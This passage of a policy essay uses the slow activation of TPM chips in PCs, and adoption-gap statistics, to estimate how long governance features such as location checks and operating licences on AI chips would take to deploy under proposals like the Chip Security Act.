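In an invented example, four companies buy a tool on the same day. Three deploy it after one, two and three years, and the fourth still hasn't after five. Each company adds one company-year to the area between the curves for every year it waits, so dividing the area by the number of buyers gives the average wait so far.

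(1 + 2 + 3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2.75 years

Leaving out the fourth company would give an average of two years, no matter how long that company kept waiting. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how long things take to happen, solves this by recording that the fourth company waited *at least* five years. *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* cites several textbooks on the subject. Fichman and Kemerer also developed tests of whether two gaps differ significantly and whether a particular gap is large enough to matter.

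The data in the 1999 article probably came from a survey that Fichman and Kemerer had already used in *The Assimilation of Software Process Innovations* (1997). They had sent a questionnaire on disk to IT departments, and 608 organisations took part. The 1997 study placed each organisation on a six-stage scale for object-oriented programming languages: awareness, interest, trial, commitment, limited deployment and general deployment. The 1999 article cites both the 1997 study and a guide to surveys by mailed disk.

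The 1999 article compares three technologies for writing software. Relational databases store data in linked tables. Fourth-generation languages let programmers describe the result they want in fewer steps than ordinary languages. Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools automate parts of designing and building a program. Fichman and Kemerer found a very pronounced gap for CASE and more moderate but still significant gaps for the other two.

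They named two characteristics that make a large gap more likely, separately or together. One is increasing returns to adoption, where a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. A company might buy such a technology early, expecting it to catch on, and then wait for others to start using it. The other is a knowledge barrier, where a company has to learn a lot before it can use what it bought.

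Both apply to the TPM, since attestation is worth more once software vendors publish lists of good hashes, and Segall's provisioning sequence takes some learning. But companies chose to buy CASE tools, whereas the TPM came with their laptops whether they wanted it or not. The TPM's acquisition curve is therefore a poor measure of demand, and a gap of a given size is weaker evidence that buyers were disappointed than it would be for CASE tools.

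Fichman and Kemerer warned that people may commit to a technology because rising sales make its widespread use look inevitable. This warning applies even more strongly to the TPM. Berger's forecast for 2013 extrapolated only shipments, so it did not show how many people would use the chip.

### What counts as deployed

Fichman and Kemerer's 1999 definition is flexible, since they noted that any two events in the process could define a gap. But Swanson objected in *How Is an IT Innovation Assimilated* that their process ended at deployment and left out what happens during use. In his account, people first experiment with a new technology and work out what it is good for. Using it then becomes routine, and eventually they take it for granted.

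Windows device encryption doesn't fit Swanson's stages well, because a technology that is on by default can reach the last stage before anyone has done the learning described in the earlier ones. The owner of a new laptop may take the TPM for granted from the first day without knowing it exists, and start learning about it only when Windows asks for a recovery password.

Another difficulty is whether to count companies or machines. Swanson cites a study by Purvis, Sambamurthy and Zmud that measured CASE tool use as the share of a company's development projects that used the tools. By a similar measure, PwC had deployed the TPM to 57 percent of its users in 2012. A survey that counted companies might have recorded PwC as a deployer in 2009, when it started.

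A cumulative count also cannot go down, even when users stop. The college that gave up on BitLocker for its Dell laptops would stay in the count. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of software developers at Microsoft, separates first use from retention, because the factors that predicted one did not predict the other. The researchers could do this because they had usage records for individual developers over time. They criticise studies based on public code repositories for treating developers who leave no public trace as non-users. Sprague's estimate of TPM use has a similar weakness, because it relied on what Wave could see.

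Researchers also disagree about whether a gap has to last. *Population Firm Interaction and the Dynamics of Assimilation Gap* (Mithani and Ravichandran, 2010) simulated 100 companies that learn from each other. A company acquires the technology if it solves the company's problem, or if about a quarter of its peers already have it. In the second case, the company cannot deploy the technology until it has learned enough from the others. Over 100 runs, the gap widened at first as companies imitated each other, then narrowed as knowledge spread. The gap peaked before cumulative acquisitions did, and its peak came later for more complex technologies and earlier for those that offered a greater advantage or fitted better with what companies already had.

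This result depends partly on how the simulation works. The simulated companies keep looking for ways to use what they have bought, and they can copy what their peers know. In practice, the number of idle TPMs kept growing for at least eight years. The gap in switched-on chips narrowed mainly because Microsoft had Windows do the set-up, so most companies never had to learn how.

A gap can also end without anyone using the technology. Fichman (2004), in *Going Beyond the Dominant Paradigm for Information Technology Innovation Research*, wrote that the "destiny" of a new technology can be anything from universal adoption to total abandonment. Apple's early Intel Macs are an example of abandonment, since their idle chips gradually went out of service with the machines.

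### Multiplying the shares

The share of machines using a feature is the product of the shares that get past each step. For local use of a TPM, such as disk encryption, the formula is:

In use = P(present) × P(on | present) × P(provisioned | on) × P(in use | provisioned)

The vertical bar means "among those that are", so the second term is the share switched on among machines that have the chip. Remote checking does not depend on local use, so its formula branches off after provisioning:

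Checked = P(present) × P(on | present) × P(provisioned | on) × P(certified | provisioned) × P(checked | certified)

Here "certified" means the chip has an identity key a server can trace to a real TPM. We assume 90 percent of machines get past each of these five steps.

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

Only 59 percent of the machines can then be checked, although no single step looks like a serious problem. For 90 percent of machines to get through all five steps, each step would need to succeed about 98 percent of the time.

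The calculation is wrong if the five figures are shares of *all* machines, as they often are when they come from separate surveys. If each survey finds that 90 percent of machines pass its step, the share that passes every step could be anywhere from 50 percent, if a different 10 percent fails each time, to 90 percent, if the same old PCs always fail. Only a survey that follows the same machines through every step can narrow that range.

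Multiplying the steps' success rates also shows where effort is worthwhile. If four steps each succeed 90 percent of the time and the fifth only 10 percent, the overall success rate is 6.6 percent. Raising one of the first four to 100 percent brings the overall rate to 7.3 percent, while raising the fifth from 10 to 20 percent brings it to 13.1 percent.

The TPM was in roughly this position in 2011. Assume that a billion PCs were in service and that each lasted four years, which leaves about 360 million of the 500 million TPM machines still running. With one to fifteen million chips in use, the shares are:

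Present: 360 million ÷ 1 billion = 36%

In use, if present: 1 to 15 million ÷ 360 million = 0.3% to 4.2%

In use, among all PCs: 0.1% to 1.5%

If every PC in the world had contained a TPM and owners had used them at the same rate, at most 4.2 percent would have been in use, so shipping more chips could do little by itself.

### Dating the TPM's deployment

The assimilation gap counts how many buyers have not deployed a technology at a given moment. For planning, it is often more useful to know how many years use runs behind presence. This lag at a share *q* is:

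Lag(*q*) = date when use reaches *q* − date when presence reaches *q*

The table gives the estimated dates for business PCs, with *q* set at 50 percent. The ranges are wide because nobody tracked the same group of machines over the whole period.

| End date | Estimate for business PCs | Years after 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| First widely deployed chip | 2003 | 0 |
| Half of new PCs have a TPM | 2005 to 2009 | 2 to 6 |
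| Half of PCs in service have one | 2008 to 2011 | 5 to 8 |
| Half have one switched on and provisioned | Late 2014 to autumn 2021 | 11 to 18 |
| Half use it for a working function | Late 2014 at the earliest, possibly not yet | 11 or more |
| Half can prove their state to a server | After November 2024, possibly not yet | 21 or more |

The estimate for PCs in service starts with Aberdeen's survey of early 2008, in which respondents thought that more than half of existing machines supported trusted computing. Companies that answered may have been more interested in the subject than most, so the range extends three years later. New sales must have reached half before the installed base did, about two years earlier if machines lasted four years and the share rose steadily. Arthur, Challener and Goldman's history of the chip supports a date as early as 2005. However, the Trusted Computing Group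 counted only about 20 million TPM computers shipped that year, a small part of the PC market.

Half of business PCs could have had their TPMs ready for use by late 2014 at the earliest. That date assumes that machines lasted four years and that every business PC bought after October 2012, when Windows 8 began preparing TPMs automatically, ran Windows 8 with a working TPM. It is optimistic, because many companies went on installing Windows 7. The later end of the range is 2021, when 52.55 percent of workstations in a Lansweeper survey met the TPM requirement for Windows 11. The survey did not count working TPM 1.2 chips as meeting the requirement, so the halfway point probably came somewhat earlier than 2021.

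The date for use cannot be earlier than the date for switching on, but no survey gives a latest possible date. For remote checking, the earliest plausible date is November 2024. NSA still knew of no finished product for continuous checks then, so half of all business PCs can hardly have been using one.

The lag between 50 percent presence and 50 percent use is therefore at least three years, from the end of 2011 to late 2014. If presence reached 50 percent in early 2008 and use still hasn't, the lag is almost nineteen years and growing. The three-year figure combines the latest plausible date for presence with the earliest for use, so the real lag is probably much longer.

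The lag depends on *q*. The industry had shipped 10 million TPMs, enough for 1 percent of a billion PCs, by 2005 at the latest. Use probably didn't reach 10 million until about 2010 or later, so the lag at 1 percent was at least five years. At 90 percent, even the date for switching on is uncertain. Lansweeper's share rose by about 22 points between 2021 and 2023, to 74.80 percent. At the same pace, it would have passed 90 percent around 2025.

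The choice of population matters just as much. More than half of *Call of Duty*'s PC players could pass a remote check by June 2026, since Activision described the pool of players who failed as small. For this group, the last end date in the table can be placed fairly precisely, at about 23 years after the first chips.

### Where the time goes

The total time from an idea to a feature in use includes designing the feature, starting production, replacing old machines and activating the new ones. Simply adding up the four gives too high a figure if some of the work overlaps:

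Total = design + production + replacement + activation − overlap

Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found a long "incubation time" between the development and launch of consumer durables (long-lasting household goods). Products with a longer incubation time also took longer to reach peak sales. A product that is slow to launch may therefore also be slow to spread, although companies buying PCs may behave differently from people buying household goods.

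The size of the old installed base can matter more than the starting date. In *Global Diffusion of Technological Innovations*, Dekimpe, Parker and Sarvary analysed how more than 160 countries replaced analogue telephone switches with digital ones. They separated the wait before a country's first digital switch from the time it took to replace all the analogue ones. France began in 1981 and ran both kinds of switch for several years. Gabon and Gambia began in 1987 and replaced everything within the year. Small countries with one central decision-maker could sometimes skip the gradual stage.

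Google had no older Chromebooks to support and could decide alone that every one would use its TPM. Windows had to support older PCs, and no single company controlled whether every PC used its TPM. Microsoft required TPM 2.0 in new models from July 2016, two years after the specification came out. If every business PC sold from then on had contained a working TPM, and PCs had lasted four years, all business PCs would have had one by mid-2020. More than a year later, Lansweeper found that little more than half did.

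The later surveys suggest why. They show a rise of 22 points in two years, or 11 points a year, and at that rate going from none to all takes about nine years. Companies may have kept their PCs much longer than four years. The rule also left out older models still on sale, and some newer PCs had their TPM turned off. Whatever the mix of causes, a forecast based on a four-year life would have been wrong by several years.

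Replacement cannot start until the new hardware is in production, but much of the work of activation can start earlier. Engineers can write drivers and set-up software while others are still designing the chip, and a company can build its attestation server while it waits for the new PCs. Windows 8 included automatic set-up two years before the Trusted Computing Group published TPM 2.0. But most of the lists of good hashes that a server needs were still missing in 2024, although vendors could have compiled them at any time in the previous twenty years.

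Suppose design takes two years and starting production takes one year. Replacing 90 percent of machines then takes 3.6 years, and technicians need another six months to turn the feature on.

| How the feature becomes usable | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The factory ships it switched on | 2 + 1 + 3.6 | 6.6 years |
| Technicians switch it on after replacement is complete | 2 + 1 + 3.6 + 0.5 | 7.1 years |
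| The first hardware proves unsuitable, and work on a second version starts after replacement | 6.6 + 6.6 | 13.2 years |

If technicians instead turn on the chip in each machine when it arrives, nearly all of their six months of work overlaps with replacement, and the total falls back to about 6.6 years. The last row shows why discovering that the hardware lacks a part is so much worse than discovering a wrong setting. Engineers could reduce the delay by starting the second design earlier, but customers would still have to replace their machines again.

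### Remote switch, site visit or new hardware

A company with 30,000 PCs that already have the feature can turn it on remotely or send technicians to do it. If the hardware lacks something essential, the company has to replace the machines. The table gives the time to reach 27,000 PCs, or 90 percent, under simple assumptions.

| Method | Assumption | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Remote switch | Each week, four-fifths of the remaining PCs connect and restart | 2 weeks |
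| Site visit | Five technicians, ten minutes per PC, eight hours a day | About 113 working days |
| New hardware | The company replaces a quarter of its PCs each year | 3.6 years |

Hiring more people speeds up only the site visits. Ten technicians can finish them in 57 days, but if a salesperson hasn't connected all month, the chip in their PC still can't be turned on remotely until they do. Replacing hardware faster means discarding PCs that still work and provisioning the new ones.

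Switching on TPMs remotely is quick only if the designers provided for it before the machines shipped. Manufacturers of PCs with TPM 1.2 had no standard setting for this until 2011.

Turning on the chip also raises only one of the shares in the formula. If the company wants trustworthy attestation and the chips have no certificates, technicians still have to visit each machine with Segall's trusted CD. The remote switch took only two weeks, but at 15 minutes per machine, the same five technicians would need another 169 working days to visit all 27,000 PCs.

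## What the TPM record implies for governance features on AI chips

In the example of 27,000 PCs, a company needed two weeks to turn on a feature remotely and 3.6 years to replace the machines. That difference is the main argument for building governance features into AI chips before any rule requires them.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where a rule required one, a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Remote attestation would let a user prove, for example, how much computation a training run had used. According to the report, once a government has mandated these features, they "need not be used immediately"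 but would allow a rapid response to new threats later.

CNAS cites the TPM's use against cheating in games as evidence that much of the technology is already widely deployed. But publishers began requiring the chip only about two decades after it first shipped.

### What the four years count

CNAS estimated that leading chip firms could close the gaps in current chips with 18 months to 4 years of work. The main difficulty would be making the hardware resist tampering, or at least show evidence of it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says the CNAS report estimated a further 4 years "for sufficiently widespread deployment", but CNAS's own summary gives only the development estimate.

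1.5 + 4 = 5.5 years

4 + 4 = 8 years

The period starts when the firms begin serious work. If they had begun in January 2024, when CNAS published, it would end between mid-2029 and early 2032, and if they had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper came out, between late 2031 and spring 2034.

"Sufficiently widespread deployment" doesn't specify a share or an end date. It probably refers to the share of chips in service that have the feature, because four years is about how long replacement would take. Suppose AI chips last five years, roughly the period over which the largest cloud companies write off their servers. With steady sales, 80 percent of the fleet would have the feature after four years. If sales double every year, the last five years' shipments are in the ratio 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so chips with the feature would outnumber the rest after one year.

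After three years: (4 + 8 + 16) ÷ 31 = 90%

After four years: (2 + 4 + 8 + 16) ÷ 31 = 97%

On this reading, the 5.5 to 8 years cover only the time until most chips have the feature. They leave out the time needed to turn it on, build a server that checks it and deal with owners who refuse. TPMs reached most business PCs between 2008 and 2011, and half of business PCs may still be unable to prove their state to a server.

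The two papers also apply the development estimate to different work. CNAS applies it to hardening a module built largely from existing functions. Ansari applies it to on-chip metering, in which the chip counts its own operations, and cites other researchers who found no working prototype. The estimate could be right for hardening the module and still be much too short for metering.

### The case for installing early

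If AI chips already have a governance feature when a government decides to require it, the government can enforce the rule without waiting for new chips to be designed, produced and installed to replace the old ones. Windows 11 showed this benefit on a small scale, since owners of PCs with a suitable firmware TPM could meet its TPM requirement by changing a setting.

The hardware may also add little to a chip's cost. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that scatters 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each block holds a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and only a valid licence can top it up. On Nvidia's H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 80 billion transistors, the blocks would account for at most half a percent of the transistors.

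10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

Governments may also have limited time to act. A few allied countries contain the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so their governments could require the feature in all such chips. Ansari argues that this concentration is weakening and may last only about as long as the mechanisms take to develop and deploy. If so, a government that waits for proof of need could be unable to mandate the feature by the time it has that proof.

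### What can still be missing

The TPM's history shows what an installed feature may lack when someone wants to use it. Some of these things are easy to add later.

| Item | What happened with the TPM | If an AI chip ships without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key and certificate | Many early chips lacked one or both | Somebody has to examine each chip, accept weaker proof or replace it |
| Remote switch | No standard setting for PCs until 2011 | A firmware update may add one, if the chip accepts updates |
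| Software | Few programs used the chip before 2012 | The vendor can write it later |
| Verifier | NSA knew of no finished product for continuous checks in 2024 | A regulator or company can build it later, or in advance |
| Tested behaviour | AMD's stutter became widely known only once many owners had the TPM on | Faults appear after the rule takes effect |
| Owner's consent | Most owners never chose to turn the chip on | A law, contract or licence has to give them a reason |

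The first item is the most serious. A dormant AI chip needs its certificate from the start, even if nobody plans to check it for years, because adding one later costs more and provides weaker proof.

Cryptography built into the circuit can also go out of date. Petrie's blocks check licences with ECDSA, a signature method that a large quantum computer could break. NSA already expects TPMs to need new cryptography for this reason. The blocks also store the public keys in memory that nobody can rewrite. If the blocks went unused for five years, a regulator might turn them on just as the signatures stopped being trustworthy.

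Testing is harder to plan for. Another design in Ansari's survey puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure between the AI chip and everything it communicates with. Nobody has yet published how much this would reduce speed. If the processor only passed data through until a rule took effect, operators would discover the slowdown only when the rule took effect and they could no longer turn the processor off.

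Leaving security features unused may also help an attacker. CNAS warns that commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. An owner who expects a future restriction could spend years studying a chip before anyone relied on it. To partly address this, CNAS recommends a public prize for finding flaws in today's chips, programmes of deliberate attack, and a staged rollout that starts in less hostile settings. These measures involve using the features early, at least on some chips, so CNAS's plan depends less on dormant hardware than the phrase "need not be used immediately" suggests.

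If a government wants to keep other features dormant and still activate them quickly, at least the update mechanism must already be active. Suppose a chip runs normally on old firmware, and a new rule requires owners to install an update that turns on location checks. An owner who dislikes the rule can keep the old firmware. CNAS's module would prevent this by blocking the chip from running without current firmware, but only if it had enforced that condition from the day the chip was sold.

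Building the verifier can take years even when the chips are suitable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that existing hardware would be enough to verify some international agreements, while others would need major investment in verification infrastructure. According to the paper, governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes installs separate, narrow-purpose equipment in the data centres. That would reduce dependence on features a chip maker had built in years earlier, but somebody would still have to install the equipment at every site.

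### How far the comparison with PCs holds

Governance features on AI chips should be easier to activate than TPMs on PCs. A few cloud companies and AI developers own a large share of the chips, so a regulator could reach many of them by negotiating with a few dozen organisations. Staff manage the machines centrally, so nobody has to guide non-technical users through firmware prompts. The chips also run firmware signed by the manufacturer. CNAS expected that, in the short term, a firmware update could add an early form of operating licence to chips meant for export.

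Faster replacement is a weaker advantage than it looks, because the AI fleet changes quickly mainly through growth. A five-year chip life is longer than the four years assumed earlier for business PCs. If sales doubled annually, a new feature would reach 90 percent of chips in three years. With steady sales it would take 4.5 years, so a slump in AI investment would delay the spread of a governance feature.

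The TPM was also passive, while CNAS's module could stop the chip. A PC owner lost nothing by ignoring the TPM in 2008, but an AI chip owner who ignored the module would lose the use of expensive hardware when the licence expired. This gives a regulator far more power to get the module activated, but also gives owners far more reason to object before they buy.

The largest difference from TPMs is that the owners an export rule is meant to catch have something to hide, while most people who left their TPMs off did not. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A smuggler will not volunteer for a location check, and may keep the machines off any network through which the manufacturer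 could reach them.

China's treatment of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export limits, shows that lawful buyers can object too. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's alleged "backdoor" risks, and pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The Chip Security Act, which would require ways of detecting diverted chips, had been introduced two months earlier and was still only a bill.

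A proposal alone was thus enough to bring a chip under suspicion. Shipping a feature turned off would probably not prevent this suspicion, because a foreign buyer cannot easily confirm that it is off or will stay off. TPM makers shipped the chip turned off partly to reassure critics, which could work because the owner controlled the switch. The same default would reassure a buyer in Beijing much less if Washington or Nvidia controlled the switch. CNAS argues that its mechanisms need neither backdoors nor secret monitoring, but a buyer would still have to trust whoever issued the licences.

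### The position in December 2026

The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). In November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might include in the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip measures that committee members wanted in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

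The Chip Security Act does not necessarily require anything in the chip. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. The Commerce Department could apparently satisfy the bill with audits, although the chairman of the House's China committee, in a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, praised it for "implementing location verification".

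Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the deadlines in the committee's text. The Commerce Department would have one year after enactment to require a mechanism on covered chips, using techniques feasible on the day of enactment. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, which it *may* then require within up to two more years. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first requirement would be due by December 2027, and a stronger one might not come until December 2030. The original version allowed 180 days for the first step. Rehman, who has no legal training, considers the longer deadlines far too slow.

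These deadlines are for issuing requirements on chips that companies export or transfer. They set no date by which most chips already abroad would have a mechanism, so an observer could record the law as "implemented" in 2027 while older chips still made up much of the total abroad.

The industry disagrees with the bill's supporters about feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Both statements could be true, since the TPM's designers could build attestation in 2003 but game publishers were still finding firmware that failed it in 2025.

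Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, free and open-source software introduced in 2025, can already do part of the job. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists its uses as mapping a customer's GPUs, monitoring their health and verifying their integrity cryptographically. To locate GPUs, it uses server data and communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

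The time a chip takes to reply puts an upper limit on its distance, because a signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends the chip a random number and gets a signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore within 1,000 kilometres of the server, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves little, since a busy network can delay it. The method depends on a key that cannot leave the chip, because otherwise a computer in Singapore could answer for a GPU somewhere else.

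On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time. That would be about 2 percent if five million were in service, but the total was probably higher and the share lower. The requirement should increase coverage, but it excludes American neoclouds and buyers that are not cloud companies.

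Customers have a motive to accept Fleet Intelligence that few TPM owners had. New US rules from November require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval.

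Confidential computing is closer to the TPM of 2008. It encrypts and isolates a customer's data while the GPU is working on it, and lets the GPU sign a report of its state. Nvidia introduced it on the H100, where it is off by default. To use it, an operator has to select the mode, reset the GPU and pair it with a processor that has matching protection. Some cloud companies sell it, but there seems to be no published count of GPUs that run with it on.

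The H100 also has counters for operations, memory access and traffic between chips. Ansari suggests that regulators could use them where cloud providers cooperate. The counters are a poor way to check an unwilling owner, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible to firmware.

| Feature | Present | On | In use | Checked by an outside party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism required by the Chip Security Act | No requirement yet | No | No | No |
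| Fleet Intelligence | Available to Nvidia's data-centre customers | Where the customer installs it | On over 100,000 GPUs | Supports export audits, but no count of checks |
| Confidential computing | On the H100 and later data-centre GPUs | Off by default on the H100 | In some cloud services, number unknown | When a customer asks for a signed report |
| H100 performance counters | Yes | Yes | For debugging and tuning | Not as a governance measure |
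| Tamper-resistant on-chip metering | No working prototype | No | No | No |

### One fleet, activated in two ways

The method of activation can matter more than the hardware. Imagine a fleet of one million identical AI chips, all with a certified identity key and a dormant location check. A government then decides that it wants 90 percent of them to answer the check. The assumptions are these:

- Building and testing the software and the verifying server takes 26 weeks after the decision.
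- Operators have to interrupt work to update a chip, so each week they update a quarter of the willing chips that remain.
- Smugglers hold 20,000 of the chips and never activate them. Another 30,000 are lawful but unreachable, for instance on isolated networks.
- With a signed update, the law requires every other owner to install it.
- With customer opt-in, the same update is available but owners choose. If the reward is strong, 80 percent of chips end up on. If there is none, 2 percent do.

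About four in five *Battlefield 6* players who had Secure Boot off turned it on to play, while Sprague estimates that at most 2 percent of TPMs are in use. Both opt-in shares come from PCs, so neither is a forecast for data centres.

With the signed update, the share that is on after *n* weeks of updating is:

0.95 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ)

It passes 90 percent in the eleventh week. The opt-in cases use the same formula with 0.80 or 0.02 in place of 0.95.

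| Activation | Half of chips answer | 90 percent answer | Smuggled share of the chips that stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed update, required by law | Week 29 | Week 37 | 40% |
| Opt-in with a strong reward | Week 30 | Never | 10% |
| Opt-in with no reward | Never | Never | 2% |

The required update reaches the halfway mark only one week before a well-rewarded opt-in, so an estimate that stopped there would make the two policies look equivalent.

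The last column shows why the remaining chips matter. A smuggled chip does not report its location, but the missing report helps identify it if nearly every lawful chip reports. After the required update, 50,000 chips do not report, and two in five of them are smuggled. Under the rewarded opt-in, 200,000 do not report, and only one in ten of them is smuggled. With no reward, a missing report is no evidence of smuggling, because the smuggled share among chips that do not report is the same as in the whole fleet.

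The government can use the clue only if it has a list of the chips and their lawful owners. CNAS says that on-chip mechanisms would need such tracking. According to Rehman, the Chip Security Act would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep such a record.

Somebody also has to follow up on silent chips. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to add work for ten full-time employees at the export control bureau, mostly on rules, licences and reports. If those ten had to investigate 50,000 silent chips individually, at one chip a day each, they would need nearly 23 years. Chips usually sit together in racks, so they would need far fewer visits. If each site had 50 silent chips, they would have 1,000 sites to visit, or 100 each.

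The result is sensitive to some of the assumptions. If the government had built and tested the server in advance, the required update would reach 90 percent of chips in 11 weeks instead of 37. If operators updated only a tenth of the remaining chips each week, it would take 54 weeks. If 11 percent of chips were smuggled or unreachable, the update would never reach 90 percent. And if the chips had shipped without usable identity keys, the government might have to wait 3 to 4.5 years after corrected chips went on sale, depending on how fast sales were growing.

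If chips needed an operating licence that expired, those that did not answer would stop working, and soon every chip still running would have passed the check. But unless their owners had another way to renew, 30,000 lawfully owned chips would be among those that stopped. A fault in the licensing server could stop the other 950,000 too. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, so legislators may soon have to weigh this risk.

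### What a deployment estimate should report

"Four years to deploy" could describe any of these cases. An estimate that a government can plan with should give the following:

- The function it covers, such as location checks or metering, because one may be ready years before another.
- The event that starts the clock, such as the first engineering work, the passage of a law or the first shipment.
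- The event that ends it, using the distinction between present, on, in use and checked.
- The share that has to reach that point, and the share of what. New exports, all chips in service and all computing capacity give different answers.
- The assumed life of a chip and growth in sales.
- What each chip has when it leaves the factory, including its key, its certificate, its default setting and a way to receive updates.
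- Who can turn the feature on, and what happens if the owner refuses.
- Who runs the verifying server, and whether it exists yet.
- How many chips have already run with the feature on in ordinary work, for how long, and with what faults.
- The number expected never to answer, and who will look for them.

For the required update in the scenario, the estimate would read: "One million chips are in service, all with certified keys. 37 weeks after the decision, 90 percent of them will respond to a location check. The 37 weeks include 26 weeks to build the server. About 50,000 chips will never respond, and 20,000 of those are smuggled. No chip has yet run the check in ordinary use."
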